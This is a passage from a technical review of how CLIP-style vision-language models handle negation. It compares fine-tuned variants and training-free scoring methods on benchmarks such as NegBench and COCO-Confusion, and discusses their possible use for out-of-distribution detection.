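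Unfamiliar classes that resemble the known ones remain difficult for every approach. On a benchmark of such classes, InterNeg had an AUROC of 82.20% and accepted 65.43% of the OOD images. ASH, which uses a conventional image classifier and no text, reached almost the same AUROC, 82.16%. The comparison doesn't include CLIPN, LSN or NegPrompt, although the results on NINCO and CIFAR-10 suggest that a check against the known class would be most useful for these similar classes.

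## Does fine-tuning on negated captions teach CLIP negation or only raise test scores?

Fine-tuning teaches CLIP something about negation, but less than the test scores suggest. It makes CLIP less likely to match a negated caption with images of the thing the caption denies. Most results are consistent with CLIP having partly learned to ignore that thing, and few show that it gives an image a lower score for containing it. Some of the improvement comes simply from more training on captioned images.

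CLIPN, LSN and NegPrompt are trained specifically to reject unfamiliar images. The models in this section are general-purpose versions of CLIP, meant to give a useful score when a user writes a prompt such as "not a photo of a dog".

### What the models train on

The recipes differ mainly in whether a negated caption is true of the image that comes with it.

| Model | Training examples | Negated captions |
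|---|---|---|
| NegCLIP | 120,000 | a small part of a broader set of misleading captions |
| ConCLIP | 228,000 | deny something visible, so they are false |
| NegationCLIP | 229,000 | deny something absent, so they are true |
| NegBench, captions only | about 30 million | true |
| NegBench, captions and multiple choice | about 70 million | true, plus sets of one true and three false captions |
| Omni-NegCLIP | 188,246 false ones, plus true ones | both kinds |
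| HANCLIP | 20,000 | false ones, plus true double negations |

NegCLIP (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) is the oldest and broadest of these models. The "Neg" refers to misleading captions used as negative examples. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) describes NegCLIP's training data as pairs such as "a child kissing an old person" and "an old person kissing a child", along with spatial relations and some negation.

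Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Power of "No"*, built CC-Neg, a dataset that pairs each image with its ordinary caption and a false caption that denies something visible. They trained their model, ConCLIP, with a modified contrastive loss that pushes each image away from its false caption. They report that accuracy rose by 3.85% on average across eight image classification datasets.

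NegationCLIP takes the opposite approach. Park and colleagues used the language model Llama 3 to suggest a plausible object for the scene described in a caption. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, checked that the object was absent, and Llama 3 then added its absence to the caption. This produced 147,000 examples. Another 82,000 came from questions with the answer "no" in a question-answering dataset, so that the captions also include negated actions and attributes. NegationCLIP freezes CLIP's image encoder and trains the text encoder with the ordinary contrastive loss.

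Plausible objects worked better than random ones. On VALSE, the test with sentences such as "There are no giraffes", random objects raised the accuracy of the smallest CLIP from 71.0% to 73.8%, and plausible ones raised it to 80.2%. But for the larger ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, plausible objects were only about one point better.

*Omni-NegCLIP* (Xu, 2026) combines both kinds of caption. One group of losses pushes images away from false denials, and another pulls them towards true ones. A further loss separates each ordinary caption from its true negated version until the angle between their embeddings is slightly more than 90 degrees, even though both captions describe the same image. Xu trains only the first six of the text encoder's twelve layers, because training a single early layer taught the model more about negation than training a single late one. This agrees with the causal tracing by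 Quantmeyer and colleagues, which found that information about "no" moves from that word to other tokens at layer 4.

### NegBench's two losses

Alhamoud and colleagues made the largest training set alongside their benchmark, NegBench. They wrote new captions for CC12M, a public collection of about 10 million captioned web images. As in the benchmark, they used LLaMA 3.1 to propose absent objects and an object detector to check them. One of the two resulting datasets has three true captions per image, each mentioning something absent. The other has four captions per image, one of which is true.

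The true captions go into CLIP's usual contrastive loss. The sets of four have their own loss, which is a softmax over the four matches:

$$L_{\text{MCQ}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \frac{e^{s_{i,c_i}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{s_{i,j}/\tau}}$$

Here $s_{i,j}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and its $j$-th caption, and $c_i$ is the index of the correct caption. The total loss is $\alpha L_{\text{CLIP}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{MCQ}}$.

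The multiple-choice loss supplies contrasts that ordinary batches mostly lack. In an ordinary batch, the nouns nearly always identify the right caption, but the four captions here mention the same few objects, so the model has to use the negation. The loss also has the same form as NegBench's multiple-choice test, and the same research group built the captions for both in much the same way. A higher score on that test may therefore reflect practice with its format.

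### The control with plain captions

Alhamoud and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on the original CC12M captions, which separates the effect of negation from the effect of more training. The table gives their COCO results, with recall@5 in the two caption columns.

| Starting model | Fine-tuning data | Ordinary captions | Negated captions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
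| CLIP | plain CC12M | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| CLIP | negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| CLIP | negated captions and multiple choice | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |
| NegCLIP | none | 68.7% | 64.4% | 28.6% |
| NegCLIP | plain CC12M | 70.2% | 66.0% | 28.9% |
| NegCLIP | negated captions | 68.6% | 67.5% | 40.4% |
| NegCLIP | negated captions and multiple choice | 69.0% | 67.0% | 56.2% |

Fine-tuning on negated captions raised CLIP's recall on negated queries by 9.8 points, but fine-tuning on plain captions alone raised it by 6.5. About two-thirds of the gain therefore needed no negation in the training data. On NegBench's video test, plain captions accounted for about half of the gain (4.1 of 7.7 points).

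The multiple-choice column is better evidence that the negated captions helped. Fine-tuning on plain captions lowered CLIP's accuracy, while fine-tuning on negated ones raised it to 47.3% without any training on the question format, so more data can't explain the improvement.

Adding the multiple-choice loss raised accuracy to 54.4% but lowered recall on negated queries to 51.9%, below the control with plain captions. On videos, recall fell to 43.9%, below the 45.8% of CLIP without fine-tuning. The multiple-choice loss had this effect even with a weight of only 1% ($\alpha$ = 0.99). With $\alpha$ at 0, accuracy reached 59.4%. The model with the highest accuracy on negation questions therefore did not have the highest recall on negated queries. For NegCLIP, however, the combined training left recall on COCO slightly above the control's.

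The NegBench abstract reports a 10% increase in recall and a 28% increase in multiple-choice accuracy, but these come from different models. The recall gain is for CLIP fine-tuned with negated captions only. NegCLIP fine-tuned with both losses achieved the accuracy gain, but its recall on negated queries rose by just 2.6 points.

### Ignoring a thing or rejecting it

Kim and colleagues draw a distinction that helps to interpret these results. Take the query "a cat without a dog" and two images that are identical except that one also contains a dog. In a simplified model where each concept has its own direction in the embedding space, let $a \geq 0$ be the strength of the dog in the second image and $\beta$ the weight that the query's embedding gives to dogs. Then

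$$s(\text{cat only}) - s(\text{cat and dog}) = -a\beta$$

If $\beta$ is positive, the image with the dog scores higher for the query, as it does in unmodified CLIP. If $\beta$ is zero, the dog has no effect on the score and the two images tie. The image without the dog scores higher only if $\beta$ is negative.

Kim and colleagues argue that contrastive training does not lead to a negative $\beta$. The images that match "a cat without a dog" contain no dogs, so the reward for matching them doesn't depend on $\beta$. Since the embedding has a fixed length, any weight on dogs leaves less for cats, so the best value of $\beta$ is zero.

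This covers only half of the contrastive loss. The other half pushes the query away from the remaining images in the batch. In the same simplified model, the loss for finding the right image changes with $\beta$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta} = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j p_j a_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to image $j$ and $a_j$ is the strength of the dog in it. The sum is positive whenever the batch contains a dog, so training does push $\beta$ below zero. But the push is weak unless the model considers an image with a dog a likely match, which mostly means an image with both a cat and a dog. Random batches seldom contain one. Fine-tuning on true negated captions could therefore teach rejection in principle, while in practice it would mostly teach the model to ignore the denied thing.

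A model can do well on most of NegBench's COCO retrieval test by ignoring the negated part of each caption, because few images contain both the wanted object and the unwanted one. CLIP fine-tuned on negated captions has nearly the same recall for ordinary and negated captions (58.5% and 57.8%), which is what we would expect if it ignored the negated part.

HANCLIP offers further evidence that this test doesn't require an understanding of absence. Le and colleagues made its true negated captions from double negations such as "There is no doubt that {caption}", which affirm the original caption and don't describe anything missing. Yet HANCLIP's recall@5 on negated queries rose from 47.9% to 56.0% for the smallest CLIP, while its multiple-choice accuracy barely changed (39.4% to 39.6%). Ordinary COCO retrieval improved too, so part of the recall gain isn't specific to negation.

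### Where the multiple-choice gain comes from

Le and colleagues also split the fine-tuned models' multiple-choice results by the form of the true caption. These models were fine-tuned with both of NegBench's losses.

| Model | True caption affirms | True caption negates | True caption is a hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.2% | 6.9% | 39.5% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 73.0% | 34.1% | 56.4% |
| NegCLIP | 47.2% | 14.8% | 16.4% |
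| NegCLIP, fine-tuned | 80.2% | 27.9% | 60.1% |

A systematic error kept CLIP far below the 25% expected from guessing on purely negated captions. Fine-tuning removed most of that error, but the fine-tuned models score 28% to 34%, only slightly better than guessing. Poor object recognition doesn't explain these low scores, since the same models answer 73% to 80% of the affirmative questions correctly.

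A model that ignores whatever follows "no" or "not" would produce roughly this pattern. It would treat "a motorbike but no person" as "a motorbike" and get the hybrid question right. But it would have no basis for choosing between "There is no person in this image" and "This image does not feature a motorbike", because it would ignore the only object each caption mentions. A detector's negation prompts are also purely negated.

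### A test that requires rejection

Every image in COCO-Confusion, a collection by Kim and colleagues, contains the wanted object, and some also contain the unwanted one, so ignoring the negation is not enough for a perfect score. The score is mean average precision, which is high when the correct images rank above the others.

| Model | One wanted object | Two wanted objects |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.2% | 60.5% |
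| NegCLIP | 64.4% | 61.4% |
| CLIP with both NegBench losses | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| NegationCLIP | 72.9% | 68.4% |

NegationCLIP does best, although it was trained on only 229,000 captions, compared with about 70 million for the NegBench model. It is less clear whether the model rejects the unwanted object. A training-free method that only removes that object from the query's embedding scores 73.2% and 70.8%, so all the fine-tuned models have scores that can be reached by ignoring the object. The comparison is also imprecise, because the unmodified CLIP in this table was trained on LAION-2B, while the fine-tuned models seem to have started from OpenAI's weights.

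### ConCLIP's shortcut

ConCLIP learned to recognise that a caption was negated, but not to tell which object it negated. Alhamoud and colleagues wrote 24 affirmative and 24 negated sentences for each of several objects, then used principal component analysis to plot the embeddings along the directions in which they varied most. For CLIP and NegCLIP, the affirmative and negated sentences overlapped. ConCLIP separated them clearly, but placed negated sentences about different objects at nearly the same point. Captions such as "flowers but not cats" also moved towards a single point. Sentence Transformer, a text-only model, distinguished both the objects and the negation, so the sentences contain enough information to make both distinctions.

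Alhamoud and colleagues blame the training data, which relies on one sentence pattern. The false captions probably contribute too. If every negated caption in an image's training example is wrong, the model can reduce its loss by moving all negated text away from all images, regardless of what is negated.

Tests built in the same way reward this shortcut. In the CC-Neg test, the model chooses between an image's ordinary caption and one that says something visible is absent. Park and colleagues point out that the negated caption is always wrong, so a program can choose correctly without using the image, just by avoiding negation words. This doesn't work on NegRefCOCOg, because every query contains a negation and the model chooses between two image crops. Xu tested the smallest version of each model on both tests.

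| Model | CC-Neg | NegRefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.7% | 57.7% |
| ConCLIP | 99.7% | 55.2% |
| NegationCLIP | 66.2% | 63.9% |
| Omni-NegCLIP | 99.6% | 64.6% |

ConCLIP is almost perfect on CC-Neg but slightly worse than unmodified CLIP on NegRefCOCOg, where guessing would score 50%. Its near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it learned negation, and so is Omni-NegCLIP's. When Xu trained Omni-NegCLIP without the loss that matches images with true negated captions, it still scored 99.6% on CC-Neg but fell to 54.8% on NegRefCOCOg.

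Xu reports gains as relative percentages, which makes them look larger. The "12.50%" improvement on NegRefCOCOg is a rise from 58.2% to 65.5%, or about seven percentage points. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that the benchmark has only 440 expressions, so Omni-NegCLIP's lead over NegationCLIP in the table is three more correct answers.

*From No to Know* (2025), a review of negation in models that combine text with images or sound, warns that adding negated examples to the training data doesn't necessarily improve comprehension, because models often pick up superficial cues instead.

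### Judging the retrieved images

Recall is an unreliable measure of negation even without such shortcuts, because NegBench counts only one labelled image as correct for each caption. Sammani and colleagues therefore used Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, to evaluate the results. For each query, a language model writes two yes-or-no questions. Qwen3-VL first checks whether the retrieved image fits the part of the query that isn't negated. If it does, Qwen3-VL then checks whether the excluded thing is absent. An image passes only if it meets both conditions.

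The next table shows results for the top-ranked image on NegBench's COCO queries, using the 8-billion-parameter judge. The last column is the pass rate divided by the share of images that fit.

| Model | Image fits | Image passes both checks | Excluded thing absent, among fitting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 46.7% | 39.4% | 84% |
| ConCLIP | 46.6% | 40.8% | 88% |
| NegCLIP | 60.9% | 51.7% | 85% |
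| CLIP fine-tuned by Alhamoud and colleagues | 49.0% | 42.7% | 87% |

NegCLIP's pass rate is 12 points higher than CLIP's almost entirely because it finds more images that fit. Among images that fit, NegCLIP's are about as likely as unmodified CLIP's to lack the excluded thing. The fine-tuned CLIP slightly lowers the share of fitting images that contain the excluded thing, from about 16% to 13%. With the larger, 32-billion-parameter judge, the figures are nearly the same (85%, 88%, 86% and 88%).

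Most COCO images contain no handbag or fork, so the excluded object is usually absent by chance, and CLIP's 84% shouldn't be taken as evidence of skill at negation. The high rate of chance success also leaves little room for improvement, which makes this a weak test of negation even with a good judge.

Using the judge changes the conclusions less than Sammani and colleagues suggest. By the original labels, CLIP's top five images included the intended one for only 47% of queries, but the judge found at least one fully correct image among them for 68%. The original labels miss some correct images, so they understate every model's performance. The ranking changes little, since NegCLIP leads by both measures and the other two fine-tuned models are nearly tied.

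This comparison probably used the version of Alhamoud and colleagues' CLIP trained with both losses, because the model's recall@5 here, 51%, is close to the 51.9% they reported for that version. The version trained on negated captions alone had a recall of 57.8% and might have done better with the judge.

### Short queries and unusual scenes

A clearer gain appears on SimpleNeg, a set of 900 short queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". Sammani and colleagues wrote the queries with the help of a language model. The models search 25,000 COCO images, and an image has to pass both of the judge's checks. These are the results with the largest judge.

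| Model | Top image passes | Average over the top five | At least one of the top five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.9% | 44.9% | 84.7% |
| ConCLIP | 30.7% | 30.2% | 63.8% |
| NegCLIP | 46.0% | 45.7% | 83.1% |
| CLIP fine-tuned by Alhamoud and colleagues | 53.1% | 49.8% | 88.0% |

The fine-tuned CLIP scores eight points higher than the original on the top-ranked image, a gap too large to be chance with 900 queries. With the two smaller judges, the gains were eight and ten points. This is the best retrieval evidence that training on negated captions helps with queries like the ones people type.

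Two other explanations remain possible. The results don't show how often the images matched the non-negated part of the query, so some of the eight points may come from better matching in general. The comparison also lacks a CLIP model fine-tuned on plain CC12M captions. On NegBench, fine-tuning on plain captions accounted for two-thirds of the recall gain.

Because of its shortcut, ConCLIP retrieved pictures of a toilet for "a kitchen with no fridge". On NegBench's longer queries it did as well as unmodified CLIP, so its embeddings don't collapse for every negated sentence. Long captions may contain enough other detail to keep their embeddings distinct.

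Sammani and colleagues also tested unusual scenes, using queries such as "a book not made of paper" and "a giraffe but not outdoors". For each query, an image generator produced ten pictures that satisfy it and ten that violate it, and a person checked them all. The top image was correct for six of the ten queries with CLIP, five with both NegCLIP and the fine-tuned CLIP, and none with ConCLIP. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning may overfit to familiar combinations, but CLIP beat NegCLIP and the fine-tuned CLIP by only one query, which is too small a difference to support any conclusion.

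### Denials with nothing else in the sentence

The fine-tuned models do much worse on a detector's negation prompts, which name only what should be absent, than on queries such as "a shopping cart but no cashier", which also name something to look for. In the "no dog" test by Alshehri and colleagues, five fine-tuned versions of CLIP scored 9% to 19%, while a model that ignored the noun would score 50%.

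Aggarwal, More and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 in *Seeing What's Not There*. They paired each photograph with ten captions, one for each class, of the form "This image does not depict a truck". For a picture of a truck, that caption is the only false one. CLIP ranked the false caption highest 89.8% of the time, about as often as it chose the right class from ordinary captions (89.5%).

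Aggarwal and colleagues tested two fine-tuned models, ConCLIP and a NegCLIP trained with both of NegBench's losses. One chose the false caption 78.7% of the time and the other 57.2%. Both are improvements, but a model that ignored the noun would choose it 10% of the time, and one that understood the negation would choose it close to 0% of the time. They describe 10% as good understanding, which is too generous because random guessing would give the same result. ConCLIP's collapse is also incomplete, since it would choose the false caption only 10% of the time if all its negated captions had the same embedding. Small differences within a tight cluster are enough to rank the classes, and they evidently still follow the noun.

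*Seeing What's Not There* reports in its abstract that explicitly removing the negated concept from the query's embedding raised the fine-tuned NegCLIP's average multiple-choice accuracy from 54.0% to 66.2%. This is further evidence that fine-tuning had not taught the model to ignore negated concepts. If it had, removing them should have changed accuracy much less.

Fine-tuning can also damage other abilities, though it doesn't always. With ordinary captions, the two fine-tuned models classified 86.8% and 83.8% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with CLIP's 89.5%. Park and colleagues, however, found that NegationCLIP lost about one point of ImageNet accuracy with the smallest CLIP and gained half a point with ViT-L/14, while ConCLIP gained one to two points on all three sizes they tried.

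### Gains outside the benchmarks

The most convincing evidence that fine-tuning does more than raise benchmark scores comes from other systems that use CLIP's text encoder. Park and colleagues replaced the text encoder in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 with NegationCLIP's, without retraining the generator. They generated five images for each of 107 prompts, such as "a street with no lights". A separate model checked whether each image contained the subject and left out what the prompt excluded.

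| Text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Images that pass |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 29.5% |
| ConCLIP | 24.3% |
| NegationCLIP | 44.9% |

NegationCLIP raised the pass rate by half, although more than half of the images still failed. It also raised the pass rate of a newer generator, SDXL, from 30.8% to 42.1%, but SDXL's score for following prompts in general fell from 0.849 to 0.802.

The same substitution helped CLIPSeg, a system that marks the part of an image matching a description. For descriptions with a negation, such as "a man with a beard not riding an elephant", NegationCLIP's encoder raised the overlap between the marked region and the correct one from 0.267 to 0.288, while ConCLIP's encoder lowered it to 0.123. On descriptions without negation, NegationCLIP's encoder made practically no difference.

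These systems weren't trained on negation questions, so familiarity with a test format can't explain the gains. But many of the gains could come from learning to ignore negated words. If a prompt negates "lights", an image generator that ignores the word will draw fewer street lights than one that responds to it.

### Would these encoders make better OOD detectors?

The papers that introduced NegationCLIP, Omni-NegCLIP, HANCLIP and the NegBench models don't test them as OOD detectors. Park and colleagues mention CLIPN and LSN only as related work tied to one task. CLIPN's second encoder did learn from negated captions, but with losses designed for detection.

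The rough calculation used earlier for unmodified CLIP can also estimate the effect of fine-tuning. If a detector keeps its accuracy $A$ when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images, it rejects a share $2A - 0.95$ of the OOD images. The VALSE accuracies for the smallest CLIP (71.0%) and NegationCLIP (80.2%) then give an FPR95 of about 53% and 35%, respectively. MCM averages 42.74% on the usual four OOD sets, so by this estimate fine-tuning could turn a plain negation prompt from a poor detector into a competitive one.

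The estimate is probably optimistic for hard cases. In VALSE, the named object is either present or absent, and usually nothing else in the picture looks much like it. The training captions have the same limitation. They negate things such as a fork on a table with no fork, so they don't teach the model that a tiger is not a cat. On NegRefCOCOg, where both image crops show the same kind of object and differ only in the negated detail, NegationCLIP reaches just 64%.

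NegationCLIP would be the easiest of these models to try. It keeps CLIP's image encoder, so a detector could use CLIP's own text encoder for "a photo of a cat" and NegationCLIP's for "not a photo of a cat", much as CLIPN combines two text encoders. This would leave accuracy on the known classes unchanged. ConCLIP would be a poor choice because its embeddings of "not a cat" and "not a cow" are nearly identical, so they would give each image almost the same baseline for every class.

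## Can "not" be handled outside the text encoder?

Negation can be handled outside the text encoder in searches that combine something wanted with something unwanted, such as "a kitchen with no fridge". CLIP recognises kitchens and fridges well, so a program can score the two separately and rank images lower for a high fridge score, without changing CLIP's weights. This does little for an out-of-distribution detector, because a prompt such as "not a cat" names only one thing, and MaxLogit already uses CLIP's score for that thing.

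### Steering the text encoder

*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* builds on the linear classifier that tells plain captions from negated ones. At each layer $l$, the classifier's weights form a vector that points from plain captions towards negated ones. Scaled to length 1, this is the negation direction $\mathbf{w}^l$. When a query contains a negation, steering moves the state at the end marker, $\mathbf{h}^l$, in that direction at every layer:

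$$\mathbf{h}^l \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{h}^l + \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{h}^l\rVert\,\mathbf{w}^l$$

Sammani and colleagues got the best results with a strength $\alpha$ of 0.13. If $\mathbf{h}^l$ and $\mathbf{w}^l$ are perpendicular, this turns the state by about 8.5 degrees. Larger values made retrieval worse because they distorted the rest of the query's meaning.

Steering needs only the classifier's 4,000 caption pairs and no images. The user has to know that a query contains a negation, but not which word it applies to.

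On SimpleNeg, the set of short negated queries, steering's top image passed both of the judge's checks for 54.3% of queries, compared with 44.9% for unmodified CLIP and 53.1% for the CLIP fine-tuned by Alhamoud and colleagues. With the two smaller judges, the fine-tuned model was one or two points ahead of steering. Steering had a clearer lead when the top five images were considered. At least one passed for 98.0% of queries, compared with 88.0% for the fine-tuned model. For "a kitchen with no fridge", all five of steering's images were correct, compared with two of unmodified CLIP's. Sammani and colleagues apparently chose the steering strength on SimpleNeg itself, so these scores may be slightly too high.

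It isn't clear why steering works. The negation direction is the same for every query, so it contains no information about fridges. If steering changed only the encoder's output, it would add roughly the same amount to an image's score for "no fridge" as for "no dog". Any effect specific to fridges must come from later layers processing the altered state. Steering by the same amount in a random direction would be a useful control.

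### Subtracting "fridge" from "kitchen"

Most of the other methods split the query into parts. The simplest version scores an image by its match with "kitchen" minus a multiple of its match with "fridge":

$$S = s_{\text{kitchen}} - \lambda\, s_{\text{fridge}}$$

The similarities below are invented.

| Image | "kitchen" | "fridge" | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen without a fridge | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.185 | −0.10 |
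| Kitchen with a fridge | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.155 | −0.25 |
| Dining room | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.150 | −0.06 |
| Beach | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.070 | −0.08 |

With no penalty (λ = 0), the kitchen with a fridge ranks first. At λ = 0.5, the correct image, the kitchen without a fridge, ranks first. At λ = 2, it falls below the dining room and even the beach. A kitchen without a fridge still looks like a place that would have one, so it matches "fridge" fairly well, and a large penalty for that match outweighs its lead on "kitchen". In this example, the correct image ranks first only when λ is between about 0.13 and 1.2.

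### SpaceVLM's regions

Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, represent "not a cat" as a region of the embedding space. They argue that a single point can't represent it, since cows, cars and beaches all fit the description. They draw a cap around each text's embedding. The cap contains every vector whose cosine with that embedding is at least $t$. The target for "a kitchen with no fridge" is the part of the "kitchen" cap that lies outside the "fridge" cap.

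To score an image, SpaceVLM takes its cosine with the direction through the middle of that region:

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\sin(\alpha + \theta/2)\,\mathbf{t}_{\text{kitchen}} - \sin(\alpha - \theta/2)\,\mathbf{t}_{\text{fridge}}}{\sin\theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two text embeddings and $\alpha = \arccos t$. (The printed equation has a plus sign, but the pseudocode has a minus, which is what the geometry requires.)

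The region is therefore reduced to a single vector, and SpaceVLM ranks images by the subtraction rule with $\lambda = \sin(\alpha-\theta/2)/\sin(\alpha+\theta/2)$. If the two texts have a cosine of 0.8, λ is 0.38 at a threshold $t$ of 0.80, 0.18 at 0.90 and practically zero at 0.95. When the cosine is below $2t^2 - 1$, the caps no longer overlap and λ becomes negative, so images score higher for containing a fridge. This may explain why Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues found that the unwanted thing reappeared in the results at high thresholds. Low thresholds brought in irrelevant images, as the large penalty does in the table.

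The proof that a single vector can't represent negation has a gap. It starts with a vector that scores every image without cats higher than every image with cats, and shows that the threshold between the two groups can't be above zero. But a threshold below zero would separate the images just as well.

SpaceVLM needs a language model to split the query, and the researchers fine-tuned one on some of NegBench's captions. They also tuned $t$ on each dataset, though accuracy varied by only about three points for $t$ between 0.90 and 0.95. In GALIP, an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder, SpaceVLM raised the share of images with the wanted thing and without the unwanted one from 27.3% to 59.7%.

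### CLIPGlasses and a learned penalty

*Not Just What's There* introduces CLIPGlasses, which learns both what to subtract and how much. One added network, the Lens, reads the text encoder's states and estimates the embedding of the negated thing. For the kitchen query, it should produce something close to "This image shows a fridge". Another network, the Frame, looks at the text and the image and predicts a weight λ between 0 and 1. If a small classifier detects a negation in the text, the score becomes

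$$S = s_{\text{query}} - \lambda \max(s_{\text{fridge}}, 0)$$

Otherwise CLIP's score stays the same. The predicted weight was highest for a plain "no" and lowest for hedged wording such as "may not be".

CLIPGlasses doesn't need the user to mark the negated words, but it does need them identified in its training captions. After training on 188,000 images from CC-Neg, it scored 96.6% on that dataset's test, compared with 99.7% for ConCLIP. This is weak evidence too, because CC-Neg's shortcut lets any method do well if it penalizes negated captions heavily enough.

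On NegBench's COCO multiple-choice test, CLIPGlasses scored 34.5%, against 25.7% for ConCLIP. It reached 35.9% when trained on only 5,000 images from COCO itself. Other researchers measured about 39% for unmodified CLIP, so CLIPGlasses may be worse than no correction. But the versions of the test may differ, since NegCLIP scored 10.2% in the same comparison and 28.6% when Alhamoud and colleagues tested it. CLIPGlasses preserved CLIP's general ability, with ImageNet accuracy falling from 53.9% to 53.3%.

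### Scoring the parts and combining them by rule

Alshehri and colleagues leave the logic to a fixed rule, an approach they call factored inference. A language model lists the things in a query and marks which ones are negated. CLIP scores each thing separately, and a sigmoid turns each score into a rough probability that the thing is present:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(s - \mu)}}, \qquad \mu = 0.22,\ \beta = 30$$

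The rule scores a negated concept as $1-p$, where $p$ is the concept's own score. For "and", it takes the harmonic mean of the scores, which stays close to the lowest one. For "or", it uses an average close to the highest.

With the invented similarities above, the kitchen without a fridge scores 0.78, the dining room 0.65, the kitchen with a fridge 0.30 and the beach 0.09. The beach obviously has no fridge, but it still scores low because the harmonic mean stays low when the match with "kitchen" is poor.

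Real queries contain more than a list of objects. When Alshehri and colleagues ranked images by these rule-based scores alone, recall@5 on NegBench's negated COCO queries was 34.5%, far below unmodified CLIP's 48.0%. Their final method, LCSE, therefore keeps CLIP's score for the whole query and adds a correction:

$$S_{\text{LCSE}} = s_{\text{query}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{rule}}}{1-p_{\text{rule}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{mean}}}{1-p_{\text{mean}}}\right]$$

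Here $p_{\text{rule}}$ is the result of the rule and $p_{\text{mean}}$ is the plain average of the probabilities before any negation. The two are equal when the query contains no logical words, so the results of ordinary searches don't change.

Alshehri and colleagues also built FACTOR-Bench, in which a model chooses between captions such as "car or bicycle" and "car and bicycle". LCSE scored 85.5%, compared with 58.3% for CLIP and 73.2% for NegationCLIP. Errors in the language model's analysis of the captions lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. The constant $\mu$ has a much larger effect, since changing it from 0.22 to 0.18 lowered accuracy on simple negation from 88.0% to 58.3%, but about 50 labelled images are enough to set it.

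LCSE also depends on how well CLIP recognises the things in the query. It scored 90.4% on questions where CLIP recognised every one of those things reliably and 76.0% on questions where CLIP recognised at least one poorly.

### Know-Thy-Not and Negation Through Affirmation

*Know-Thy-Not* limits the size of the penalty. Kim and colleagues remove the "fridge" direction from the query's embedding, which gives $\tilde{\mathbf{t}}$, and then penalise the image according to how its match with "fridge" compares with its match with "kitchen". With one wanted thing, their formula reduces to

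$$S = \tilde{\mathbf{t}}\cdot\mathbf{v} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-50(s_{\text{fridge}} - s_{\text{kitchen}})}} - \frac{1}{4}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the image's embedding and $N$ is the number of candidates. Suppose $\tilde{\mathbf{t}}$ matches the four images as well as "kitchen" does. The kitchen without a fridge then scores 0.40, the dining room 0.34, the kitchen with a fridge 0.28 and the beach 0.11.

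On COCO-Confusion, this raised CLIP's mean average precision from 63.2% to 82.8%, compared with 73.2% for only removing the unwanted object from the query's embedding. The 9.6-point difference is good evidence that the penalty makes CLIP reject the unwanted object rather than just ignore it.

*Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel et al.) describes NAES, which deletes the negated words and matches the image against the rest of the query. It then adjusts the score slightly according to how well the image matches the unwanted thing, and reduces this adjustment when the image matches the wanted thing poorly. On NegBench's negated COCO queries, deleting the words and combining two prompt wordings raised recall@1 from 25.0% to 31.7%, and the adjustment raised it to 33.3%. Most of the gain on this test therefore came from ignoring the negated words.

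Ignoring the negated part of a caption fails for captions such as "There is no fridge", because nothing remains to match. With deletion alone, NAES correctly answered only 0.1% of the COCO multiple-choice questions whose true caption was purely negated. For these captions it uses a reflected score, $2c - e$, where $e$ is the strongest match with "fridge" among several crops of the image and $c$ is a boundary between presence and absence, fitted on other photographs. This raised accuracy on those questions to 68.1%.

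The next table compares NegBench results for the methods with the largest gains. Each cell gives the result for unmodified CLIP ViT-B/32, followed by the result with the method.

| Method | CLIP weights | COCO multiple choice | VOC2007 multiple choice | Negated COCO queries, recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceVLM | OpenAI | 39.2% → 66.3% | 37.9% → 81.1% | 47.9% → 55.1% |
| LCSE | OpenAI | 39.3% → 60.3% | 38.7% → 73.3% | 48.0% → 50.8% |
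| NAES | OpenAI | 39.3% → 70.3% | 38.7% → 81.0% | 47.9% → 56.4% |
| NAES | LAION-2B | 24.8% → 74.6% | 27.6% → 81.4% | 57.3% → 64.7% |
| Know-Thy-Not | LAION-2B | 24.4% → 79.5% | 27.2% → 92.1% | 57.9% → 62.0% |

All of them beat the best fine-tuned model on COCO multiple choice, which scored 56.2%. A second version of NAES reached 82.4% on COCO and 93.0% on VOC2007 with the LAION-2B weights, but it processes the competing captions before scoring each one. Its accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points with six or eight captions instead of four.

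### When the query is only "not a cat"

None of these researchers tested their methods on OOD detection, so this analysis relies on their formulas. Factored inference, the simplest case, scores "not a cat" as $1-p$, where $p$ increases with the image's match to "cat". If a detector applies this score to the best-matching class and rejects images with a high score, it ranks images exactly as MaxLogit does, with the same AUROC and FPR95.

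LCSE adds something to this. For a single negated thing, its correction simplifies to $-2(s_c - \mu)$, which gives

$$S_{\text{LCSE}} = s_{\neg c} - 2s_c + 2\mu = 0.44 - s_c + \delta$$

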